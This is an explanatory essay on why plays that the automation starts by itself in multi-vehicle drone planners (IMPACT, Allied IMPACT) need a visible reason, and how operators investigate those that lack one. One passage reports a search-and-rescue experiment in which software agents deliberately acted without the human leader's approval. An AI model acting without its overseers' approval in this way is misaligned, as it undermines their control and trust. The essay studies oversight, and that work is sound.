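# Why automatically initiated plays in a multi-vehicle planner need a visible reason, and how operators investigate those that lack one

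## Multi-vehicle planners and the plays they carry out

A multi-vehicle planner is software that lets one person, the operator, direct several uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles or boats at once. The operator chooses predefined tasks, which designers call plays, rather than steering the vehicles. A play might be to inspect a point or watch a stretch of road, and the software works out which vehicle should go and by what route. The operator usually starts each play, but some planners can also start plays on their own, so vehicles may set off for reasons the operator does not know.

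Suppose an operator is guarding a military base with a dozen vehicles and is busy sending one of them to check a report of an unidentified boat. Elsewhere on the map, a drone leaves its patrol of the perimeter, and a play the operator did not call appears in the list of active plays with that drone's symbol on it. The map does not show why the drone left. It may be on its way to relay radio signals for another aircraft that is about to fly out of range, in which case the operator should probably leave it alone. It may also be the wrong drone to take, because the operator had a reason for keeping it on that part of the fence.

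### Plays and playbooks

The idea of a play comes from team sport. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) used the quarterback, the player who directs the attack in American football, as one of their models. A quarterback can start a complicated movement with a few words by naming a play the team has practised, rather than telling each of his ten teammates how to move. This works because every player has learned the same definition of the play and the quarterback can trust each of them to adapt it to the situation on the field.

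Miller and colleagues wanted the same economy for drones. They reported that each uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan took four or five people to control, often by joystick. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was funding work to let one person control five or more armed drones in a realistic simulation, and nobody can steer five aircraft at once by joystick.

A play names a task, and the software works out the movements needed to carry it out. With a joystick, the operator commands each movement directly, such as turning left, climbing or slowing down, and only the operator knows its purpose. To use plays, the operator and the software need a common description of the tasks, which Miller and colleagues called a shared task model. The model is a tree of tasks and subtasks. In their example, a ground attack consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out, with the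 option of suppressing the enemy's air defences. A plan that includes suppression must contain one of three methods (artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack).

The operator turns this general tree into a particular plan by choosing among the branches and filling in values, such as the location of the objective. A fully detailed plan would include details such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, which nobody can know before take-off, so the operator stops at whatever level suits the time available. An automated planner then fills in the rest until the vehicles' control software has enough to act on. It keeps to the operator's choices or reports why it can find no workable plan within those limits.

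Calling a play in flight is the quickest use of the tree. A pilot might order an uncrewed wingman to reconnoitre an area, leaving the path and speed to the drone. In Miller and colleagues' scheme, the order authorises any variation of the play's subtasks. The pilot gives up fine control so that the order is quick to give, but still knows why the area needs looking at before giving it. Miller and colleagues also often required the human to supply details that planning software might have been able to choose, such as the target.

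### The IMPACT station

IMPACT, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, applied the playbook idea to a mixed fleet ("UxV" means an uncrewed vehicle of any type). The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the project together with other services. *Fusion* (Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper, 2015) describes it as a three-year effort covering fiscal years 2014 to 2016. The Fusion software framework runs behind the station's screens and connects the operator to the planning programs. By the end of the project, the system helped one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base, according to Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*.

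The first version that the laboratory tested with military personnel had six vehicles (three in the air, two on the ground and one on the water) and offered thirteen plays. The second had twelve vehicles, four of each kind and some of them armed, and offered twenty-five plays and two types of patrol.

The operator sits in front of four screens. The upper centre screen has a live map that always shows the current state of the world. The left screen holds reference material, and the right one shows the pictures from the vehicles' cameras. The lower centre screen has a second map and most of the controls. Its designers call it the sandbox because actions there do not take effect at once. Rowe and colleagues explain that the operator can use it to examine and adjust a plan that the software has proposed before committing any vehicle. The designers also intended it for replaying past events to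 see what had happened.

The maps show much of their information through colour and line style. Vehicles on patrol are grey and their routes are white. When a vehicle joins a play, it and its route change to that play's colour, which all vehicles in the play share. Routes in use are drawn as solid lines, and routes still under development are dashed. Each type of play has a round icon with a small picture inside: a plus sign for watching a point, a line for a road and a square for an area. Marks around the icon's rim show which kinds of vehicle are taking part. The operator can also open a list of the active plays and check their progress.

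The operator's job is to react to events. Most vehicles patrol by default. Messages arrive in a chat window from a commander and from a separate sensor operator, who watches the camera pictures and reports what they show. When something needs attention, the operator takes one or more vehicles off patrol and gives them a play. The operator also has routine duties, such as photographing all four sides of a certain building at set intervals, and answers the commander's questions about how long it would take to get a show of force in place at one of the gates.

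All this makes the list crowded. In the trials of the second version, eight operators each worked two one-hour sessions with IMPACT and together made 388 play calls, about one per operator every two and a half minutes. An operator working at that pace could easily overlook an extra play or mistake it for one called a few minutes earlier.

### An ordinary play, from command to moving vehicle

Say the commander asks for a look at the flight line, where the base parks its aircraft. The operator right-clicks that spot on the sandbox map and gets a ring of icons for only the plays that make sense there. The operator picks air surveillance, which is also available from a panel of icons or by voice. This sets the type of play and the place, and in the simplest case the operator has to supply nothing more.

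Rowe and colleagues describe how the software fills in the rest. Fusion passes the goal to an intelligent agent, a program that allocates vehicles, which picks one by comparing factors such as travel time, fuel and weather. A separate route planner then plots the quickest path that avoids the no-fly zones. The result returns to the sandbox as a candidate plan.

The planner has not yet sent a vehicle. The operator can accept the candidate, pick a different vehicle, or change details such as the camera or the pattern the drone flies over the target. The operator may also have information that the software lacks. For example, if haze has rolled in, a drone with an ordinary camera may be a poor choice however close it is. When the operator clicks a check mark to accept the plan, the drone leaves its patrol. Another component then monitors the play's progress and, as *Lessons Learned and Future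 Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes, alerts the operator if, for instance, the vehicle will not arrive on time.

Operators must accept a play as a separate step after calling it, and they can forget to do so. In the second set of trials, two operators called plays by voice but didn't confirm them straight away. They moved on to other plays and left the first ones open on the screen, and the first plays took more than fourteen minutes on average to complete. This is a nuisance but a safe failure, because the vehicles stay where they are until the operator consents.

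The programs behind the sequence send each other messages in several formats, and the operator sees none of this. Rowe and colleagues consider it a strength of the design that all the deliberation seems to happen inside Fusion. That seems right for a play the operator has called, because the operator knows how it began and has little use for a list of the programs that worked on it.

### When the software starts the play

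When a play starts without an operator's command, the software chooses the type of play and the place as well as the vehicle and the route. On the map, the drone's grey symbol takes on a colour, a solid line extends ahead of it, and an icon shows the task, such as surveillance of a point. The operator can see what the drone is doing and where it is going, but not what triggered the play, unless a designer has added that to the map.

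When an operator calls a play, the station doesn't need to show the reason, because the operator already knows about the event that prompted it. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes the operator's main job as completing tasks that arise from events in the base defence mission, often by using plays. The operator reads a message, judges that it calls for a response and chooses a play before touching an icon. When the software starts the play, the operator comes in only after these steps. The station then has to show the operator the play's purpose, which used to be conveyed by the operator's command, but a station designed around operator commands has no natural place for it.

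This gap is easy to miss because the second version of IMPACT did explain some of its choices. Its displays gave the rationale behind a proposed plan and used symbols to show the constraints that had shaped it. These help an operator understand why one drone is going instead of another, or why it is taking a longer route, but not why there is a play at all. For an automatic play, the operator needs to know that first. Otherwise the other explanations are hard to use, because the choice of drone for relaying a signal matters only if somebody needs the signal relayed.

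How much time the operator has to find out why a play started depends on who has the final say. An operator is *in the loop* when an action cannot happen without the operator's approval, and *on the loop* when the action goes ahead by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. The operator who calls a play in IMPACT is in the loop twice, first when giving the command and then when accepting the plan. When a play is automatic, the software may prepare it and wait for a click, which keeps the operator in the loop, or launch it and leave the operator on the loop to cancel it. Miller and colleagues allowed for both in 2002, writing that a supervisor may hand over full authority or may require the subordinate to check back before certain steps. Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, describe the IMPACT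 station in similar terms, with control that ranges from manual to fully autonomous and can differ from one vehicle or task to another.

Operators need to know the reason for a play whether they are in the loop or on the loop. An operator in the loop needs it to decide whether to approve the play, and would otherwise be approving a movement without knowing its purpose. An operator on the loop starts looking for the reason after the drone has already left. The drone is away from its patrol while the operator works out why, and cancelling the play as a precaution may cut off another aircraft's radio link.

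None of this arose in the original IMPACT, because the operator initiated every play. The second version moved closer to automatic initiation with a task manager, which turned a chat message, such as a report of an unidentified boat, into a checklist of steps, some with a button that opened the matching play. Three of the eight operators called plays that way, but they still had to press the button. Later versions introduced automatic initiation, after developers had connected the station to software that checks flights against rules on restricted airspace and radio range.

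One of those versions was Allied IMPACT, which joined the American station to British, Australian and Canadian software for a military exercise in Australia. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) quotes Commander Paul Hornsby, who likened controlling such different machines to getting "lions, tigers and bears to hunt as one species". If the operator's settings allowed it, Allied IMPACT could reroute a drone, or send one out as a radio relay, without the operator commanding that play.

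## How the planner starts a play without being asked

Allied IMPACT uses several programs to start a play automatically. One detects a problem, another selects a response, and a third determines whether the response needs the operator's approval. Two more pick a vehicle and plot its route. Each program has only part of the reason for the play, so what the operator learns depends on what each one passes to the next.

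Pongracic and colleagues report that the version of the system at the 2018 exercise combined 22 components from 14 organisations, and that one operator used it to manage 17 vehicles, six of them real. The components communicate through a central hub, where each one publishes messages and subscribes to the kinds it needs. The route planner, for example, needs requests for plays but not the commander's chat messages.

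A hub makes it easier to combine software from many teams, because no team has to know how the others' programs work internally. But a request doesn't include the reason for it unless a designer adds one, and the receiving program will usually do its job just as well without it.

*Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust* (Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Allied IMPACT, a change to a single piece of information can alter the screen display, the vehicles' limits and the available tasks. The operator then has trouble working out what caused an unexpected response. These changes often come while the operator is busy with another job.

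### The plan monitor

The plan monitor compares running plays with their expected progress. Its developers built it on Rainbow, a framework for software that adjusts itself while it runs. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created Rainbow for ordinary computer systems, such as a web service that must add servers when users wait too long.

Rainbow works as a loop. Probes collect raw data, in this case messages from the hub. Gauges use the data to update a model of the vehicles and their plays, including values such as a vehicle's remaining energy and time to destination. An evaluator checks those values against preset limits. If a value breaks a limit, the plan monitor chooses a strategy, which is a prepared response to that kind of problem. Effectors carry out the strategy by sending messages to other programs.

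The evaluation happens in near real time. Suppose a drone has to reach the flight line within 120 seconds. It sets off with an estimated flight time of 100 seconds but meets a headwind. The probes pick up its position and speed, and a gauge calculates that the trip will now take 135 seconds. The evaluator detects that this is over the limit, and the plan monitor selects its strategy for a late arrival.

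The plan monitor now has most of the material for a good explanation. Its model contains the affected play, the value that broke the limit and the size of the gap, but not the reason for the limit. Somebody chose 120 seconds, perhaps because an intruder could reach a parked aircraft in that time. Because the model has only the number, the software will react to a drone that is one second late even when the second makes no difference.

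A late arrival normally triggers a warning, such as a colour change in the plan monitor's panel, and the operator decides how to respond. The plan monitor can change a running plan by itself only under specific conditions, and to do so it depends on another program that checks flights against rules.

### The policy checker

That program is COMPACT, short for Configurable Operating Model Policy Automation for Control of Tasks. It is meant to keep uncrewed vehicles safe where crewed ones are also operating. COMPACT monitors the drones for policy breaches while they carry out their plays, such as entering a restricted zone or leaving communications range.

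A drone can be about to break one of these rules while its play is otherwise going well. It may be on time with plenty of fuel, but on a route that crosses airspace somebody closed a minute ago. An operator who checked the play's timing and fuel would see no problem, so a response to a policy breach is more likely to surprise the operator than a response to a late arrival.

COMPACT publishes an alert rather than redirecting the drone itself. The alert reaches the hub through a bridge, a program that passes messages between COMPACT and the rest of the system. The alert has to identify the vehicle and the type of breach, because the plan monitor needs both to select a strategy. COMPACT may also have calculated how soon the breach will happen and how far the drone is from the boundary, but those details reach the hub only if the alert includes them and the bridge passes them on.

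### The task manager

When one of the plan monitor's strategies requires work, such as rerouting a drone, the plan monitor publishes a message that causes the task manager to create a task. The task manager keeps the list of tasks to be done and assigns each one to the operator or to the automation.

Events of this kind or chat messages can start a task. The task manager scans the chat for text patterns that its developers have linked to particular types of task. For instance, a report of an unidentified boat near the pier would match one of these patterns. When a task corresponds directly to a play, the task manager also fills in the play's details.

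Matching text this way is fast but crude. A later message might report that the boat near the pier is friendly, using many of the same words as the first, and a badly chosen pattern would match both. The designers expected the task manager to create some tasks by mistake. In 2016, when it was still a partly working prototype, they wanted it to learn from the operator's corrections and to learn when to create tasks by observing what the operator did in different situations.

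Learned triggers would be harder to explain than fixed ones. If the trigger is a fixed pattern, a designer can show the operator the message and highlight the words that matched. If the software learned the trigger from the operator's past behaviour, the best available explanation may be that the operator has usually called this play in similar circumstances. Even if true, that explanation could leave the operator wondering how the circumstances were similar.

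An operator investigating a mistaken task from the chat can start with the message, which is still in the chat window. But a task from an event begins with messages between programs, which the operator sees only if a designer has provided a display for them.

In simulated trials of Allied IMPACT, Pongracic and colleagues gave military experts four types of event and 35 tasks in an hour, or more than one task every two minutes. The workload was acceptable overall, though the experts dropped some of the less valuable tasks. An operator that busy has good reason to let the software handle some tasks on its own.

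### Working agreements

The task manager assigns tasks according to working agreements, which specify how much the automation may do with each type of task. An agreement may let the automation carry out the task at once, require the operator's approval first, or leave the task entirely to the operator. The designers modelled these agreements on the understandings that human colleagues have about who handles what.

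An operator might, for example, let the software reroute drones around restricted zones but choose to approve every relay play, because a relay pulls another drone off patrol.

The main argument for letting the software act at once is speed. A drone heading for closed airspace keeps flying while the operator reads a message about something else. According to Pongracic and colleagues, all seven experts in the simulated trials thought Allied IMPACT could shorten the response to new events. One wrote that it "is able to create plays quicker than a human".

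The designers also believed that working agreements would increase operators' trust, because operators could predict what the software would do. Operators can do this only if they remember the settings, and even then only in general terms. An operator may know that the software can start relay plays, but not that it will start one in the next five minutes with a drone the operator was about to use.

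The operator also gives permission before there is a particular drone or breach to consider, perhaps at the start of a shift. When a play starts hours later, a notice that read "started under working agreement" would be accurate but almost useless, because the agreement explains why the software was allowed to act, not what it was responding to.

In a 2018 account of the software, operators configure the agreements themselves and so decide what the automation may do. An operator who chose a setting may remember it when a play appears, but one who takes over a colleague's settings at a shift change may not know that the software can start that type of play.

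The design also includes an override that lets the operator take full control of a piece of work, at which point the working agreement no longer applies. The designers noted that people who have an override may rely on the automation less than they should. An operator who can't tell why a play started has an obvious reason to use the override, even when the play was a good idea.

### Falcon-42 and the radio relay

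In an example from the 2018 account, a drone called Falcon-42 is about to fly out of communications range. Suppose the operator sent it to follow a suspicious boat out to sea and has since turned to a problem at one of the base's gates.

COMPACT detects that Falcon-42 is approaching the limit of its range and generates a policy violation. At this step, the software identifies the specific drone and rule that caused everything that follows. COMPACT passes the warning on, and it reaches the plan monitor.

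The plan monitor updates its model and selects a strategy. A weak radio link can be remedied by placing another vehicle where it can pass signals between Falcon-42 and the base, so the plan monitor publishes a request for a communications relay play. The play now has both a cause, the weak link, and a purpose, relaying signals. Because the plan monitor is the only program in the sequence that has handled both the warning and the request, it is the natural place to record that the warning led to the request. Later programs can work from the request alone.

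The task manager receives the request and creates the relay play. If the working agreement gives the automation authority over this type of task, the play can go ahead without a click from the operator. The operator may well ask why nobody sought approval, and the task manager has the information to answer. It does not need to pass this information to the programs that choose the vehicle and the route.

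Those programs then do the same work as for a play that the operator calls. Suppose the allocation agent picks a drone from the perimeter patrol because it is closest, and the route planner works out a path to a suitable position. The reasons for these decisions explain only the choice of drone and route. Both programs can make them without any information about COMPACT's warning.

Part of the original reason probably survives to the end. The play has to contain Falcon-42's identity or position, because the route planner needs one of them to work out where the relay drone should go. A designer could use this to draw a line on the map between the two drones. The line would show which aircraft the relay was helping, but not what had gone wrong or how urgent the problem was.

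When the drone leaves the perimeter, COMPACT has the details of the breach, and the plan monitor has the link between the breach and the play. The task manager has the permission, and the allocation agent has the reasons for choosing that drone. A recorder on the hub can combine this information into a graph of causes and effects. Without that record or a message explaining the play, the operator has to work out from the map why the drone left.

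The map is a poor guide to why the drone left the fence, because a different aircraft has the problem. An operator will naturally look first at the drone that moved, but its fuel is fine and nothing nearby is unusual. The aircraft with the problem is several miles away, still following its boat, and looks normal.

The relay can also cause problems elsewhere. If the drone on the perimeter was the closest to the flight line, help will now take longer to get there. The operator might notice that change before learning about the relay, and would then have two unexplained changes with the same cause.

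### A predicted breach or an actual one

The 2018 account is inconsistent about what triggers the relay. In one place, Falcon-42 is about to leave communications range when COMPACT generates the violation. In another, the plan monitor requests a relay after a vehicle has violated the range policy. The system may have been able to respond to both, but an operator needs to know which one has occurred.

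If the breach is only a prediction, Falcon-42 is still in contact, and the operator could turn it back, shorten its route or tell it to wait. The operator may also know that the prediction is wrong. For example, the boat may be about to reach a sandbar and have to turn towards the shore, in which case the relay would waste a drone. Cancelling the relay is fairly safe as long as there is time to change course.

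If Falcon-42 has already lost contact, a new command may not reach it, and its symbol on the map may show its last reported position rather than its current one. The relay may be the quickest way to regain control, so an operator who cancels the play to return the other drone to its patrol could prolong the loss of contact. The same play therefore calls for different decisions in the two cases.

The word "violation" can hide this difference. In the Falcon-42 example, COMPACT generates a policy violation while the drone is still in range. An operator who saw only "policy violation" would reasonably conclude that the drone had already left. "Falcon-42 will leave radio range in 40 seconds" would be much clearer, but COMPACT would have to calculate the time and the other programs would have to pass it along.

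The difference also matters after the mission. A relay that arrives in time prevents the predicted breach, so an operator who looks back may find that Falcon-42 never lost contact and conclude that the relay was unnecessary. Pongracic and colleagues report that the evaluation team at the 2018 exercise used the number of plan monitor and COMPACT violations as one of its measures of performance. Such a count is hard to interpret unless it separates breaches that happened from those the system predicted and prevented.

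### Rerouting a drone around a restricted area

The same programs can respond to a restricted zone. Suppose Falcon-42 is on its way to inspect a point when somebody closes an area of airspace ahead of it. COMPACT predicts that the drone will enter the area and publishes an alert. The plan monitor updates its model and selects a strategy, which sends a message to the task manager. The task manager creates a task to reroute the drone. If the working agreement allows the automation to reroute vehicles, the task runs immediately.

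In this case the software gives the operator the main part of the reason. The task comes with a notification that the vehicle will enter a restricted area on its present course, so the operator knows which vehicle is involved, which rule it would break and that it hasn't broken it yet. The 2018 account doesn't describe an equivalent notification for the relay, although the relay is harder to understand from the map.

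The notification is most obviously useful when the operator has to approve the new route. If the task runs immediately, the operator may not read the notification until the drone has turned. It can still explain the turn if it stays on the screen after the task is complete. A task list that removes finished items would remove the explanation just when the operator looks for it.

Even without a notification, a reroute is easier to work out than a relay. The restricted zone becomes part of IMPACT's map data, so the operator can see the drone's path bend around it. The vehicle that changed course is the one that had the problem, and it is still carrying out the play the operator gave it. A relay adds a new play and uses a second vehicle. The limit of radio range may also depend on terrain and transmitter locations, so it is harder to judge by eye than the edge of a zone.

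A reroute can still have consequences that the operator wouldn't guess. The longer path might make the drone late, which would break one of the plan monitor's arrival limits and produce a separate warning. An operator who had missed the reroute might blame the drone or the weather. The two warnings would be much more useful together, because the operator could see that avoiding the closed area caused the delay.

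The 2018 account is also inconsistent about which program reroutes the vehicle. In one passage the task manager executes the task, while in another Fusion creates the restricted zone and tries to reroute the vehicle. In a diagram of the same example, the plan monitor does the rerouting on the operator's behalf. All three may play a part, and a developer looking for a fault would want to know exactly what each one did. For the operator, knowing which program acted is much less useful than knowing that the old route crossed a closed area.

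### Plays that come from a wider goal

Allied IMPACT could also start plays for reasons other than a breach. MAPLE, the British control framework that connected IMPACT to real vehicles, added a mission planner that worked from goals such as protecting the base. If a report placed hostile forces at a location, that goal could lead to a play that sent a drone to look. The reason for the flight would then be the goal together with the report.

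The reason for a play of this kind can stop being valid while the drone is still in the air. If the report turns out to be false, the drone is flying out to look for forces that were never there, and the operator may want it for something else. A notice that gave the reason at the start would now be out of date. The software would need to keep the report linked to the play so it could alert the operator when the report changed.

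When IMPACT planned missions for real vehicles, a person on the MAPLE side had to approve every one, whatever the working agreement allowed. A relay play could start in IMPACT without the operator's approval but still need that person's approval before a real aircraft moved. That person would also need to know about Falcon-42, but might not have its position on the screen.

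## What happens when a play appears without a reason

In IMPACT, no drone left its patrol for a play until the operator had accepted the plan. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues explained in the *ISAP 2017 Proceedings* that the operator keeps authority over the vehicles, and they listed avoiding "automation surprises", in which an automated system does something its user didn't expect, among the benefits. A working agreement that lets Allied IMPACT launch relay plays by itself removes that approval step for relays, so the operator needs another way to understand why a drone has left its patrol.

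### From an unexplained play to a wrong decision

The operator first has to notice the play. Someone dealing with a problem at a gate may not look at the perimeter for several minutes, and by then the drone may be far from its patrol. An alert would draw attention to the play sooner, but it would also interrupt the work at the gate.

When a play appears without a reason, the operator has to judge whether it makes sense. Suppose COMPACT has the wrong position for a radio mast and wrongly predicts that Falcon-42 will lose contact. The relay that follows is useless, but it looks exactly like a useful one on the map.

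An operator who doesn't know why a relay play started may cancel it when Falcon-42 needs it, or leave it running when it is useless and the fence needs watching. The operator can look for the cause first, but that delays dealing with the gate.

Operators are more likely to notice that they wrongly cancelled an automatic play than that they wrongly left one running. If they cancel a relay that Falcon-42 needs, the error soon becomes obvious because the aircraft drops out of contact, but nothing happens when they leave a useless relay running unless somebody comes over the fence. Over many shifts, operators would probably learn to leave automatic plays alone, whether or not the plays were any good.

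A stated reason mainly helps operators judge a play they have already noticed. Evidence that operators notice automatic actions late is therefore mostly an argument for better alerts. The case for showing reasons depends on whether operators misjudge the actions they do notice, and on how much time they lose trying to understand them.

### Automation surprise among airline pilots

Airline pilots had a similar problem in the 1980s, when computers took over much of the navigation and speed control. Earl Wiener (1989) studied Boeing 757 crews for NASA in *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft*. He found that the automation still surprised about 55% of the pilots he surveyed after more than a year of flying the aircraft. They typically asked what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods later got similar results from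 pilots of another Boeing model at a different airline.

The 55% figure shows that experience doesn't remove the problem, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem is. A pilot puzzled by the automation once that year could give the same answer as one puzzled every week. The figure also combines pilots who couldn't tell what the automation was doing with pilots who could tell what it was doing but not why. An operator looking at an unexplained relay is like the second group.

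Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings (1997) reported in *Automation Surprises* that crews seldom discovered their misunderstanding from the displays that showed the state of the automation, and usually discovered it when the aircraft did something odd. This is the best evidence that people notice automatic actions late. The difficulty is probably greater for someone managing a fleet, because the operator of Allied IMPACT can't feel a vehicle turn, as a pilot can, and has to spot one moving symbol among as many as 17.

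Some of the surprises started with the crew's own inputs, and others started when the automation switched modes by itself as conditions changed. A working agreement can combine both causes, because the operator authorises relay plays in advance and a range warning later triggers one.

Automation surprises are usually harmless, at least in airliners. In *Automation Surprise*, Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported an average of about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. An airliner normally has two pilots and follows a planned route, so the crew often has time to sort out a surprise before it matters. An operator defending a base has less time, but the survey is a good reason not to assume that every unexplained action leads to a bad outcome.

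### What the IMPACT evaluations tested

The Air Force Research Laboratory ran the first evaluation of IMPACT mainly to find faults in the design. It recruited seven volunteers from an Air Force base. Three had flown drones and four worked in base security. One ran out of time, so six completed the study. After about an hour of training, each did one 20-minute mission, calling about five plays in response to chat messages. They then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

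In their feedback, operators complained that the touchscreen missed their presses and that the voice system misheard them. They called every play themselves, so there were no plays that started automatically for them to complain about.

Draper and colleagues report that in the second, more demanding evaluation, the eight operators, all familiar with base defence or uncrewed vehicles, also carried out two one-hour missions each with a baseline system. Half of the operators used the baseline first. It had the route planner but did not recommend vehicles, monitor plans or accept voice commands. The researchers made some missions harder by changing the number and timing of the tasks.

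Operators performed better with IMPACT on several measures and needed fewer mouse clicks to carry out a play. They rated it higher on all ten items of the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. All eight operators gave it the highest score for potential value, and seven did so for its help with workload.

These scores are very good, but they are for a station in which the operator made the decisions. The comparison also changed several features at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An operator who likes a system that proposes a good route in seconds might not like one that sends the drone without asking. Draper and colleagues report ratings rather than operators' comments, and the ratings don't separate these two kinds of help.

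Draper and colleagues explain that the software agent could monitor the vehicles' positions and, on its own initiative, recommend an "opportunistic" play, such as inspecting the fuel dump because a vehicle was already nearby. An operator who saw the recommendation without that reason might easily think something was wrong at the fuel dump and treat the inspection as urgent.

In IMPACT this misunderstanding would have done little harm, because the operator had time to think about the plan before any vehicle moved. If the software had launched the inspection by itself, the operator might have diverted other vehicles to deal with an intruder who didn't exist, even though the inspection itself was correct and harmless.

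In the second evaluation, operators could ask the software questions aloud, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. The voice system got about a third of their words wrong, and they used it for only three of their play calls. Even so, they used it to get most of the information they needed to answer the commander's questions. Busy people will apparently put up with an unreliable tool to avoid searching through several screens, which suggests that many would not search for long to find out why a play had started.

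### A teammate that starts its own tasks

Elizabeth Frost's 2019 study at Wright State University, which used a control station for base defence, came closer to automatic initiation. Of its 24 participants, 12 worked with a human teammate and 12 with a software agent. Each participant completed four 30-minute trials, which covered two levels of mission complexity and two ways of organising the team.

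In the operator-driven arrangement, the participant supervised and handed out the work. In the role-driven arrangement, each teammate had a role and could begin that role's tasks without waiting for the participant to delegate them. The role-driven teams did better on every measure of team performance, and participants reported a lower workload.

This is the most direct evidence that software should sometimes start work unasked. It conflicts with the idea that people always need to know why an action began, but two features of the study make the conflict smaller than it looks. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) reports that each teammate had a separate set of vehicles. When the teammate started a task, the participant's own vehicles stayed where they were. In Allied IMPACT, by contrast, an automatic relay play can take a drone that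 the operator is relying on.

The reason for a task was also easy to find. Participants and their teammates shared a task manager, and selecting a task opened a window that included the chat message that had triggered it. The study therefore tested whether a teammate should wait for permission, but not what happens when a teammate acts and the reason is missing. Even with the message available, participants asked for a more obvious connection between tasks and the plays that served them.

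Frost also compared the human and software teammates. Teams performed equally well with either, but participants trusted the human teammates more and rated them as more reliable. The pairs of people also communicated more.

One explanation is that people tell each other what they are doing and why, which makes their actions easier to trust. Participants may also have been more generous to a person than to a program. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because different participants rated the two kinds of teammate and Frost didn't vary how much the software explained. It does show that good results alone may not earn software the same trust as a person. An operator might therefore cancel an automatic play even though the software has a good record, but a trust rating is only indirect evidence of what people would cancel.

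Another experiment, on search and rescue, set out to damage trust by having two software agents act without the human leader's approval, starting about a third of the way through the mission. One agent then tried to repair the damage by promising to do better and lowering its own level of automation. The experimenters evidently thought that acting without approval was harmful enough to need a remedy, and part of that remedy was to give authority back to the person. Frost's results suggest that the harm depends heavily on whether people have agreed beforehand that the agent may act.

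### The experts at Autonomous Warrior 2018

Allied IMPACT could start plays on its own, so the 2018 exercise at Jervis Bay in Australia is the most relevant test of the station itself. Pongracic and colleagues describe six live trials, based on smuggling, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base. An experienced operator ran the system while seven military experts from Australia, Britain, the United States and Canada watched, commented on it and rated it. The experts ran it themselves in seven one-hour simulated trials.

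An expert who is only watching has more time than an operator to work out why a vehicle has moved, so the simulated trials are the better guide to how confusing an automatic play would be. However, an expert who had just watched the live trials might have found the system easier to follow than a newcomer would.

The teams completed more than 92% of the mission on average and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. Besides praising the system's speed, six of the seven experts saw great value in it, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. One expert wrote that he or she "could easily figure out what my assets were doing at a given time".

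That last comment is encouraging, but it covers only what the vehicles were doing, which the map already shows well, and not why. The experts' high ratings for awareness of the situation may also reflect only what they knew about the vehicles' actions.

Ratings of trust and teamwork varied somewhat, which Pongracic and colleagues suggest was because the system was immature, the experts didn't fully understand it, or both. Knowing which would be useful, because an immature system needs repairs, while a poorly understood one needs better explanations or more training. The expert who praised the system's awareness display also wrote that people would need more practice to build trust and learn "the nuances of the system". For automatic plays, those nuances presumably include when the software will act and what it will react to.

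The evaluation's measures included predictability and observability, meaning how well people can see what the system is doing. If automatic plays had repeatedly confused an expert, those ratings could have reflected it. However, the listed measures don't include whether an expert could give the reason for a particular play, how long it took to find that reason, or how many useful plays the experts cancelled by mistake.

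The experts may also have had some reasons available, because the system included a component called Narrative that could explain a plan or report where information came from if the operator asked. The published results don't compare trials in which people used those explanations with trials in which they didn't. The experts' approval is therefore evidence that a system with automatic plays can be useful, but not that the plays would have been just as useful without explanations.

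### How long a search might take

The exercise allows a rough estimate of how long it takes to look for a reason. Operators took an average of 69 seconds to answer a question from the commander, with a spread of 45 seconds around that average. To answer, they had to find a particular fact with the station's tools, as an operator also has to do after an unexplained play.

In the simulated trials, a new task arrived about every 103 seconds. If finding the cause of a play took as long as answering the commander, it would take two-thirds of the time until the next task. The search might also finish too late. For example, if Falcon-42 were 40 seconds from the edge of radio range, it would be out of contact before an average search ended.

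Finding the reason for an unexplained relay could take more or less time than this comparison suggests. The commander's question gives the operator something to look for, while an unexplained relay does not even show which vehicle has the problem, so the search could easily take longer. An operator who remembers that Falcon-42 is following a boat out to sea might guess the reason at once, but would still need to check it, since a drone flying out to sea could also be going to help look for the boat.

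Operators may not take the time to investigate a play that appears without a reason. Checking a play that is probably fine is the kind of low-value task that the experts dropped when they were busy. A missing reason may therefore lead to unchecked plays rather than long searches, which would make the problem harder to detect in an evaluation.

### When an action needs no explanation

Most automated actions go unexplained, and most people are happy with that. A busy operator doesn't need a drone's autopilot to explain every small turn into the wind, or a notice about anything else the software does correctly every time. People who received a stream of such notices would learn to ignore them all. The Dutch survey supports this view, since the pilots' surprises rarely did harm. So do Frost's role-driven teams, which did better when a teammate could just do the work.

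Suppose the software starts 20 plays during a shift and gets 19 of them right. Investigating each one for 69 seconds would take the operator 23 minutes, while accepting all 20 would waste one drone's time on one play. Accepting everything would be sensible unless the wrong play left something important unguarded.

Reading a reason already on the screen would take much less time than investigating. If each reason took three seconds to read, the operator could read all 20 in a minute and would have a chance of catching the wrong play. The objection is therefore stronger against making operators investigate every action than against showing a few words beside the play's icon.

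A good record also makes people less likely to notice when automation fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to watch an automated system that monitored engine gauges while they did two other tasks by hand. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between good and poor performance. When watching the system was their only task, people caught the failures well. An operator of a dozen vehicles always has other tasks, so this is fairly strong evidence that busy operators will accept some bad plays. The experiment did not test whether a stated reason would have helped people catch the failures.

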